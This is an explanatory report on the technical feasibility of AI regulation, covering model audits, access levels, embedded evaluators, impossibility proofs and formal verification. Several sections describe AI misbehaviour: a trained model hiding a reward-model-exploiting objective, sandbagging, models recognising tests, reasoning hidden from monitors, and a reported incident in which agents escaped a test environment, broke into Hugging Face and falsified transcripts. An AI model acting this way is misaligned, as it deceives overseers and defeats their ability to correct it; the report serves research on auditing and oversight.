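# Is AI regulation technically feasible? Claims about what can be inspected, measured, tracked and enforced, and how they have been tested

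## What does it mean to say that an AI rule cannot be implemented?

AI regulation is the laws and binding rules on how companies and public bodies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. People disagree about which rules are wise, and also about which ones anybody could carry out. An infeasibility claim is the claim that nobody could put a rule into practice, or check that others obey it, with available or foreseeable technology, whatever the rule's merits.

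Three such claims are common. The first is that inspectors cannot vouch for an AI model because its own engineers do not understand it. The second is that tests of what a model can do are unreliable, because a model that fails a test may still have the ability. The third is that once an exporter has shipped AI chips abroad, the government that permitted the sale cannot tell where they are.

### Models, chips and the organisations that hold them

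Most of the contested rules concern large neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random. The training software feeds in a stretch of text, has the network predict the next word or word fragment (a token), measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. A shorter phase, fine-tuning, then adjusts the weights further, using sample answers or people's preferences between answers. No programmer writes the resulting skills down as instructions. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) quotes one AI researcher: "We built it, we trained it, but we don't know what it's doing." The skills are spread across the weights, and an inspector learns much less from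 reading the weights than from reading ordinary program code.

The arithmetic used to train an AI model is counted in FLOPs, single floating-point operations such as one multiplication. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report any training run above 10^26 FLOPs. A run of that size occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for months.

The facts a regulator might want are scattered across many organizations, and the regulator usually starts with none of them. Chip makers such as Nvidia know what they sold and who the first buyer was. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out large clusters of chips and can see a customer's bills, power use and network traffic. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold the weights, the training data and the results of their own tests. The hospitals, banks and employers that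 use a model see how it behaves in practice.

Beyond obtaining those facts, implementing a rule can involve verification, audits and enforcement. Verification means establishing whether a stated fact is true. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from open-ended assessment. Finding out what data went into a model is assessment, while confirming or refuting a claim that the developer trained a particular model on a particular dataset is verification. An audit is broader and involves someone other than the builder examining a system or a company against stated criteria, which may include verifying many separate facts. Enforcement means detecting breaches and imposing consequences for them.

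A regime can manage one of these and fail at another. US rules require sponsors of clinical trials to report their results to a federal database, where a missing report is easy to spot. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, cite a study that found that almost 55 percent of the trials it sampled were in breach. Late sponsors risked penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials avoided imposing them.

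### Six meanings of "infeasible"

The word covers at least six situations, and an answer to one of them may leave the others untouched.

Some demands are impossible in principle. Guha and colleagues point to a proof that certain mathematical definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, so no system could comply with a law that required all of them. Exhaustive testing is also impossible for practical purposes. Reuel and colleagues calculate that a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^94 different inputs just twenty tokens long, compared with an estimated 10^80 particles in the observable universe. More money cannot make such demands achievable, so the demands have to change.

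Sometimes people say a rule cannot be implemented because nobody has yet built the tool it needs. An engineer can refute that claim by building the tool. For example, chips with a protected processing area could in theory sign a statement of exactly which program they ran, which is called attestation. Reuel and colleagues describe this idea but note that the firmware to do it on existing hardware was lacking.

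Other tools exist but make too many mistakes. Guha and colleagues, for example, cite evidence that software for recognising AI-written text was inaccurate and biased against non-native English speakers. The acceptable error rate depends on the use. A university that expels students based on a detector's result needs a far more accurate detector than a researcher who wants a rough estimate of how much of the web is machine-written.

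A rule may also be called infeasible because complying with it takes too much computation or because the paperwork is too expensive. Cryptographers can use zero-knowledge proofs to prove some statements about a model without revealing its weights, but when Reuel and colleagues surveyed the field, these proofs took too much computation for large models. Marino and Lane cite an estimate from 2021, three years before the EU adopted its AI Act, that compliance could account for up to 17 percent of the total cost of an AI system. Whether that makes a rule infeasible or merely expensive is a judgement about what the rule is worth, which a better cost estimate would not settle.

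Many checks work only if the party being checked cooperates. A camera or an image generator can attach a record of origin to a picture, but anyone can remove it. A cloud provider may be able to recognise a large training run from its pattern of chip use, unless the customer splits the job across several accounts and providers. "Proof-of-learning" was designed to show that a developer had done the computation behind a model, but other researchers found ways to forge the proof with little computation. A successful trial with willing firms is weak evidence against this kind of objection, because the check has to survive a skilled and well-funded attempt to beat it.

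Finally, an agency may be unable to run a check that is routine for a good laboratory, because it lacks expert staff or the legal power to demand access. Fewer than one percent of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government in 2022, according to figures that Guha and colleagues cite. Legislatures can change both staffing and legal powers, so claims of this sort are more about budgets and statutes than about computer science.

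### How the wording changes the problem

If a rule that no model may help make a weapon is read as a guarantee, a developer must show that none of a practically endless number of possible inputs will draw out useful help. Testing cannot show this. A tester who gets dangerous instructions from a model knows that it has the ability, but a tester who gets none can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the questions were poor. According to Reuel and colleagues, such tests therefore give only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. The word "help" adds another problem, because taken literally it would also cover what an encyclopaedia does. In a widely reported exercise at MIT, chatbots gave students without scientific training pointers towards causing a pandemic, and Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia.

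Now suppose the rule forbids releasing a model that makes a novice clearly more likely to succeed than an internet search would. An experiment can test for this by giving one group the model and another group a search engine, then comparing their results. The objection is then about cost and accuracy, since studies with human subjects are expensive and therefore uncommon, and a small one can easily miss a real effect.

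A third version requires the developer to run a specified set of tests before release, keep the records and report the results to an agency. None of this is impossible, and where suitable tests exist, the developer can start without inventing anything new. The remaining doubts are about evasion and staffing. The developer may not have made a serious effort to bring out the model's full ability, or may have tested a different model from the one the public now uses. Reuel and colleagues still listed checking whether the models match as an open problem. The agency may also have nobody with the time and training to read the report.

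Under the weaker wording, a developer can fully meet the reporting duty and still release a model that helps somebody build a weapon. Guha and colleagues call this sort of gap between a rule and the harm it is meant to prevent "regulatory mismatch". The difference in wording also means that two sides arguing about feasibility can both be right, if one is talking about the guarantee and the other about the duty to test.

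### Four questions to put to a claim

A vague claim that a rule is infeasible becomes testable once the person making it answers four questions. What fact must someone establish for the rule to work? How could they establish it? Who would want to hide it, and what resources could they use to do so? What error rate can the rule tolerate?

Whether a test is accurate enough to implement a rule depends on how the regulator uses the results. Marino and Lane distinguish two errors, passing a system that breaks the rules and failing one that obeys them, and consider the first especially serious. But the second can also make a rule unworkable when there are many systems to test. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted over 120,000 of them when Guha and colleagues were writing. Suppose ten of those break some rule, and a test catches nine of the ten while wrongly flagging one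 percent of the rest. The regulator gets about 1,209 alarms, of which nine are genuine. An alarm from this test would be worthless as grounds for a fine, but the test would still cut the number of models that need a closer look about a hundredfold.

### Two inventories of the problem, as of 2024

Guha and colleagues examined the four tools that dominated American proposals for regulating AI: disclosure to the public, registration with the government, licensing and auditing. They define a tool as technically feasible if there are engineering solutions that experts agree on, and as institutionally feasible if the executive branch is able to develop and run it. They found both technical and institutional problems with all four.

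Even disclosure, which looks the easiest to implement, has been incomplete. When a 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish lists of their own uses of AI, at most half of the agencies with demonstrable uses did so, and Customs and Border Protection at first left out its face-matching system. A registration rule has to define who must register, but researchers had no agreed measure of dangerous capability. A developer could also make a model more capable after registering it, by fine-tuning it or connecting it to other software. Licensing is difficult because the technology is so general. Crash tests imitate known kinds of crash, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use to imitate, and it changes so often that regulators would have to decide which updates require a new licence. Auditors lacked common standards, and New York City twice postponed enforcing its law on bias audits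 of hiring software amid requests to clarify what the audits involved.

This list is serious, but the same article also contains contrary evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, so licensing already works to some extent for narrow products. Financial auditing, which Guha and colleagues treat as a model, has a poor record by the standard that critics apply to AI. Its overseers expected to find deficiencies in 40 percent of the audits they inspected for 2022, yet public companies still have audits every year. Requiring consensus solutions is also demanding, since it would exclude a method that works but that experts still dispute. Guha and colleagues themselves recommend reporting of harmful incidents and third-party audits under an oversight body, so they do not seem to consider regulation unworkable.

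Reuel and colleagues, who first circulated their survey in July 2024, described the missing tools in more technical detail. On assessment, they found no reliable way to tell whether testing had uncovered most of a model's weaknesses. On access, outsiders could usually reach the leading models only through interfaces too limited for much serious research, and developers often replaced a model without notice, so earlier findings could not be repeated. On verification, the leading protocol for proving what data went into a model could miss small harmful additions, and it required the developer to hand over confidential data, code and weights. There was also no way to know where a chip was or who owned it after export.

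A catalogue of open problems leaves out the solved ones, so it cannot show what share of the necessary tools exists. Reuel and colleagues also decline to predict whether solutions are feasible. Most of their entries are problems of the "not yet built", "too inaccurate" or "too costly" kind, and very few describe something impossible. The agreement between the two works is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because Neel Guha is an author of both. Each work describes the tools available when it was written, and engineers may since have closed any given gap.

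### Who makes these claims

Some supporters of AI regulation also make infeasibility claims. Marino and Lane want compliance with AI law to succeed, but they argue that people cannot achieve it by hand. An AI product may contain dozens of models from outside suppliers and change continually, so it will have changed by the time a human assessor finishes. They propose software with two parts, an "Inspector" that diagnoses breaches and a "Mechanic" that repairs them. Their argument is a forecast and is not based on an experiment. The proposed software also has a feasibility problem, because the Inspector needs trustworthy information from suppliers who may be mistaken or dishonest, and Marino and Lane acknowledge that verifying such information remotely is still an open problem.

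Companies that call a rule unworkable, as the semiconductor industry has done over chip tracking, often stand to lose money by it. That is a good reason to check their claims, but they may still be right. Companies can also gain from claiming that a rule is workable. Pymetrics, which sells AI hiring tools, built its own audit tool and then lobbied for New York City's audit law. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed licensing to the US Senate, and Guha and colleagues think licensing is the regulatory tool most likely to shut out smaller competitors.

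## Can outsiders inspect a model that nobody fully understands?

Engineers can often predict how a machine will behave in untested conditions because they know how its parts work. An inspector cannot predict a neural network's behavior that way. She can run it on many inputs and look at the results, but critics of model audits argue that she cannot be certain from those results how it will behave on other inputs.

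In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) base this objection on a comparison with cars and drugs, for which regulators have a causal theory that connects the cases they tested to the ones they did not. US regulators crash new cars at 35 miles an hour. Force equals mass times acceleration, and a car decelerates less when it hits a wall more slowly, so a car that protects its passengers at 35 will also protect them at 20. Similarly, if a drug's effect depends on the dose per kilogram of body weight, a trial's results for patients of a certain weight should hold for later patients of about the same weight.

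Nobody has such a theory for a large neural network. Training strengthens any correlation that helps predict the right answer, including accidental ones. Some models, for example, tended to answer "yes" to any question containing the words "Do you see a". Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. The regulator's test happens to include the word "help" in every dangerous request and in no safe one. A toy that has learned only to refuse requests containing "help" gets a perfect score, but still answers a child who asks for bomb-making instructions without using that word. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that a benchmark of any size cannot currently show how a model will behave on new inputs, and that full disclosure of the training data and the network's design would not change this.

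The conclusion holds for guarantees, but it is too strong for estimates. Opinion pollsters use random samples to estimate how people will vote without a causal theory of why, and a regulator could test the toy the same way. A large random sample of children's real requests would probably include some dangerous ones that lack the word "help", and the toy would fail. If it handled 3,000 random requests without a mistake, the regulator could be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than about one request in a thousand. That estimate no longer holds if children start using the toy differently, and it is little use against an attacker who can try a million requests until one succeeds. Tests therefore suit a rule about average performance in a known use much better than a rule about the worst that a skilled attacker could do. Stanovsky and colleagues do not reject regulation, and they recommend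 human approval in high-risk uses and clear warnings about possible failures in the rest.

### The claim that the problem was solved

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, told the US and British authorities that AI models were no longer "black boxes" whose logic nobody can follow. Its 2023 letter to President Biden said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The letter's signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack. The firm, which did not identify the advancements, repeated the sentence in its *written evidence on Large Language Models* to a House of Lords committee, as part of its case for open-source models.

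Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, rejected the claim. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false. Carmack later said he had not proofread the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had told a US Senate forum the same thing, conceded the point when pressed. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) collected these replies in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* They campaign against the development of superhuman AI and have reasons to stress how little anyone understands, but two of the people they quote, Carmack and Casado, had backed the claim. Anthropic's interpretability researchers introduce their work on the *Transformer Circuits Thread* by saying of AI models that "nobody really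 knows how they work internally".

### What each kind of access allows

An auditor can find faults in a model without fully understanding it, but how much she can find depends on the access the developer gives her. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares black-box, white-box and "outside-the-box" access.

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. This is enough to show that a model has some fault, or to measure how often it errs on a given set of questions. But she has to guess which inputs might expose faults, and she learns little about why the model failed. She may not be able to tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.

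White-box access also lets an auditor see the model's weights and internal activity. The auditor can then calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use the results to search for inputs that get past the model's safeguards. The auditor can also briefly fine-tune the model to see whether it has skills it did not show, which helps when a model is sandbagging (performing below its real ability on a test).

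She can also examine activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular input. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a 2024 demonstration by Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. The researchers asked a small Meta model, Llama 3.1-8B, whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and it chose 9.11. They then checked which parts of the network were most active. Some of these usually respond to dates, the September 11 attacks or Bible verses, and 9.11 comes after 9.9 when the numbers are read as dates or verses. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model gave the right answer. They found the fault, but doing so took considerable ingenuity, whereas a programmer could easily have found such a fault in a five-line program.

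Outside-the-box access covers information beyond the model itself, such as its documentation, training data and code, the developer's test results, and conversations with staff. An auditor can check whether the training data included the test questions, and staff can tell her about failures that don't appear in published reports.

Companies worry that white-box access will leak their weights to competitors or thieves. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can run analyses through a restricted interface, or on the company's premises, without taking a copy of the weights. Secrecy is therefore a weaker reason to call white-box audits infeasible, though someone still has to build and guard those facilities.

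The timing of access also matters. Until recently, outside testers often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argued that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before the public can use it. Apollo carries out such evaluations and was seeking deeper access, but an incident two months earlier supports its argument. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so outsiders testing only finished products would not have examined it.

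The investigation that followed also shows how uneven access can be. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they could not question the main model, and that OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more skillful ones. The investigators had many documents but no white-box access, and the agents under investigation had written most of those documents.

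### A blind test of auditing

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors can find a model's hidden goal. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a secret goal, then asked teams who did not know the goal to investigate the model.

The objective concerned reward models, which are AI models that score the main model's answers during training so that it learns to give answers that score well. Marks and colleagues first wrote documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the main model on them. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases in its answers. It began to exploit the remaining ones too, although nobody had rewarded it for this. This suggested that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward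 models, as well as a set of separate habits. Finally, the researchers trained it not to admit the objective when asked.

Four teams took part. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model inputs and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many separate features, some of which a person can recognise and label. Marks and colleagues also describe a method that requires little knowledge of the network's interior. A chatbot is still a text predictor, so an auditor can have it write the user's side of a conversation. The model had been trained to hide its objective only when writing the assistant's side, so the text it wrote for the user could reveal the objective.

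The result supports the case for deeper access, but only four teams took part, and the three winners had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. The teams also knew there was something to find, which an inspector of an ordinary model would not. Marks and colleagues had planted the objective using documents that described it, and the teams could find those documents by searching the training data. A harmful goal that a model picked up by accident might leave no such evidence in the data. A developer who wanted to deceive inspectors could also hide a fault much more carefully, and cryptographers have shown that some planted backdoors are, in theory, undetectable.

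Human teams are slow and expensive, so researchers have since had AI agents play the same game. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that a single run of its agent found the hidden objective 13 percent of the time, and that combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42 percent. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. Its agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other AI models to write varied questions. White-box tools sometimes helped, but several tools that revealed useful evidence when tested on their own did not make the agent more successful. An investigator, human or AI, who cannot interpret what the tools show gains little from having the weights.

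A newer tool puts its results into ordinary language, which makes them easier to interpret. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model under study to turn an activation into a written description, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of its information. In tests on a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and they could succeed even without the training data. This partly answers the worry that the teams in the original game depended on finding the planted documents.

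Before releasing its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used the tool to look for signs that the model recognised it was being tested without mentioning this in its answers. The researchers found such cases and confirmed their findings by other methods. They needed that confirmation because the tool's training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true or even readable ones.

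### How far interpretability has come

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to explain fully how a network works by breaking it into understandable components and describing how they interact. On December 3, 2026, its leader announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that the team had shifted towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey wrote that a complete explanation had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models at work, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems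 directly.

Two of the leading teams have given full understanding a lower priority, which is a reason not to require developers to explain everything their models do. A rule that requires developers to look for particular warning signs inside a model is easier to meet, provided the regulator treats finding none as only weak evidence that the model is safe.

Auditors may also need white-box access more in the future. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read this "chain of thought". But Lindsey warns that more capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, an auditor who sees only text would learn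 less from each new model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that publishing some safety-relevant information would help criminals or competitors, so outsiders examine it privately and then publish their conclusions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto those conclusions but can require METR to remove certain sensitive details.

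METR had already begun a study at Anthropic in August of how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that the models' abilities on well-specified tasks were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

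METR also disagreed publicly with its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only public information could hardly have challenged Anthropic on this point.

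Readers cannot check the reasoning, however. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers advance faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even the people who saw all the evidence remained unsure, because much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

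OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would have employee-like access there too. Two months later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced pilot agreements with four organisations, each with its own task:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. It can question copies of the model saved at different points in the run, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits.
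- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers training, testing and use inside the company.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, with access to a handful of models and their unedited reasoning.
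- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the models' internals, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work.

The agreements set different limits on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish anything based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Transluce's agreement goes further and forbids it to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would have included the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce's *Announcing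 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the organisation's access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

Other safety researchers were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported both the criticism and OpenAI's reply.

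The technology doesn't require any of these restrictions. OpenAI's engineers could give an assessor a Slack account in minutes, and Anthropic could let METR publish the evidence it redacted. The companies have commercial and security reasons for refusing, some of them good, but a legislature could weigh those reasons differently. It could, for instance, require companies to show confidential evidence to a regulator bound by secrecy.

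More access would not resolve an objection from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that auditors lack something definite to audit when the risk is loss of control over AI. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on a safety test only because its training taught it to pass such tests. For the gravest risks, the embedded evaluators are therefore doing research and giving expert opinions more than auditing against a standard. The objection is weaker for simpler facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised or whether its monitors cover all of its internal models.

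In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much an audit can establish. The lowest resembles the outside testing that companies already commission, in which auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely on much of what the company tells them. The next levels add deeper access to confidential material, a wider look at the organisation, and checks that continue over time. The highest requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the company were trying to deceive the auditors, and it is meant to be strong enough to support a treaty between rival states. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They do not think the highest is feasible yet. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI fall well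 short of the highest level, since the companies choose what the evaluators see. The claim that AI audits are infeasible is therefore true only of the top of the scale, since auditors are already working at the bottom.

### When opacity is the user's problem

Some laws avoid the difficulty by requiring whoever uses a model to explain its decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, US lenders that refuse someone credit must give the specific reasons. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, took the view that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. It also said that failing to understand its own methods is no defence for a lender.

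The bureau also said that explanations produced by software after a decision only approximate what the model did. The lender must therefore be able to confirm that they are accurate, which may be impossible with some models. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against simply ticking the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form. For example, if a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" is probably too vague a reason.

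The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it applies even if the bureau withdraws its circulars. Circulars are only guidance, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025.

This approach works for credit because lenders have an alternative. They can score applicants with a simple formula that adds points for income, debts and missed payments, and read the reasons for a refusal directly from the formula. They may lose some accuracy, but they can still lend. Developers of general-purpose language models have no simpler substitute, so a law requiring specific and accurate reasons for everything a chatbot writes would in effect ban chatbots.

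## Do mathematical impossibility proofs rule out AI regulation?

Auditors who lack access or tools today may have them in a few years, but a mathematical proof of impossibility is permanent. Such a proof would be the strongest claim of infeasibility, and some writers argue that such proofs already exist for AI. But a theorem rules out only what it states, under its assumptions, so it counts against a regulation only if the regulation requires exactly what the theorem shows to be impossible.

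### The containment argument

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which asks whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Suppose somebody had written a checker that could. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about all programs.

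In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every "non-trivial" property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to AI. They imagined a perfect safety checker, which correctly predicts for any program and input whether running it will harm people. For any program, someone could write a second one that first runs the original in isolation and then does something harmful. The second program harms people only if the original stops. A perfect safety checker could therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

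Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligent AI by assuming that such an AI could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that total containment is impossible in principle, but concede that an approximate checker could have an arbitrarily small, nonzero error rate. This concession matters more for regulation than the theorem does, because regulators of aircraft and medicines already accept small risks.

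### Checking particular programs

In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University objected that nobody needs to check every program. It compared the problem to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers routinely predict what a specific piece of code will do, and they can write code to be easier to check.

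Some short programs are hard to check. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes one that goes through the even numbers greater than 2 and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled when he wrote the paper. But such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs, of which about 1.6 percent performed the forbidden action. Among the programs whose behaviour he could establish, running each for 128 steps was enough to identify every one that did so. This is only mildly reassuring about AI, since a capable model trying to get past a checker could deliberately write programs that are hard to check.

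CSER also suggested building AI that does not run arbitrary programs, but today's AI agents write and run code in general-purpose languages. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) argues that anyone who lets an agent do this and then tries to govern it by analysing its programs is attempting what Rice proved impossible.

The theorem rules out only a checker that never accepts an unsafe program and never rejects a safe one. One of the two ways around it is to reject every program that the checker cannot prove safe. The Linux operating system does this with small programs that extend its core, so it rejects some harmless ones.

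The other approach is to watch what a program does instead of predicting it from the code. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a monitor can stop every action on a list of forbidden ones without interfering with anything else, provided it sees each action before it happens and can block it. A regulator can't assume that a monitor will have this control, since AI agents escaped from a restricted test environment at OpenAI in July 2026. The list also has to name the harmful actions in advance, and some harmful programs take only ordinary actions, such as writing a file whose contents are harmful.

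Amer and colleagues also consider filters on what a chatbot writes. If the chatbot could produce any text of any length, a perfect filter would exist only if an algorithm could decide which texts the rule forbids. An algorithm can do that for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on every false statement of arithmetic. When no algorithm can decide, any filter makes infinitely many mistakes, but these may all concern texts that the chatbot almost never writes. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed pattern of use and any chosen error rate above zero, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks no more than that share of the permitted text. The proof gives no general method for finding the filter. They advise lawmakers to specify a tolerated error rate and the kinds of use and attacker it applies to.

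### Real models are finite

Turing's and Rice's theorems also assume computers with unlimited time and memory. A language model reads a limited amount of text and performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model whose input is L bits long has only 2^L possible inputs. Somebody could in principle run the model on each of them and examine the answers, so whether it ever misbehaves is decidable.

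This helps little in practice, because there are far too many possible twenty-token inputs to test one by one. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a checker with access only to inputs and outputs has to try every input in the worst case.

The argument from finite inputs also fails when engineers run a model in a loop, as they do to build an agent, because the loop may have no fixed end. Limiting the number of steps makes the question decidable again, but Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, a checker that is never wrong has to do roughly as much computation as running the program for the whole time allowed. For real systems, then, the obstacle is the amount of computation needed, which varies greatly with the system and the property being checked.

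### What engineers can prove about neural networks

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a property for every input in some range, without testing each input. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies neural networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. It proves that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. For NP-complete problems, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution (here, an input that violates the property), but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof uses ReLUs to imitate the "and", "or" and "not" of logic puzzles already known to be NP-complete, so a fast verifier for these networks would also solve those puzzles quickly.

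The problem is hard because each ReLU either passes its number on or blocks it, so a network of n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations to consider. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and Katz and colleagues found that their program could ignore many of the units in practice. They tested it on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype system that warns unmanned aircraft of collisions. Among other things, they proved that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do when it is close and on a collision course.

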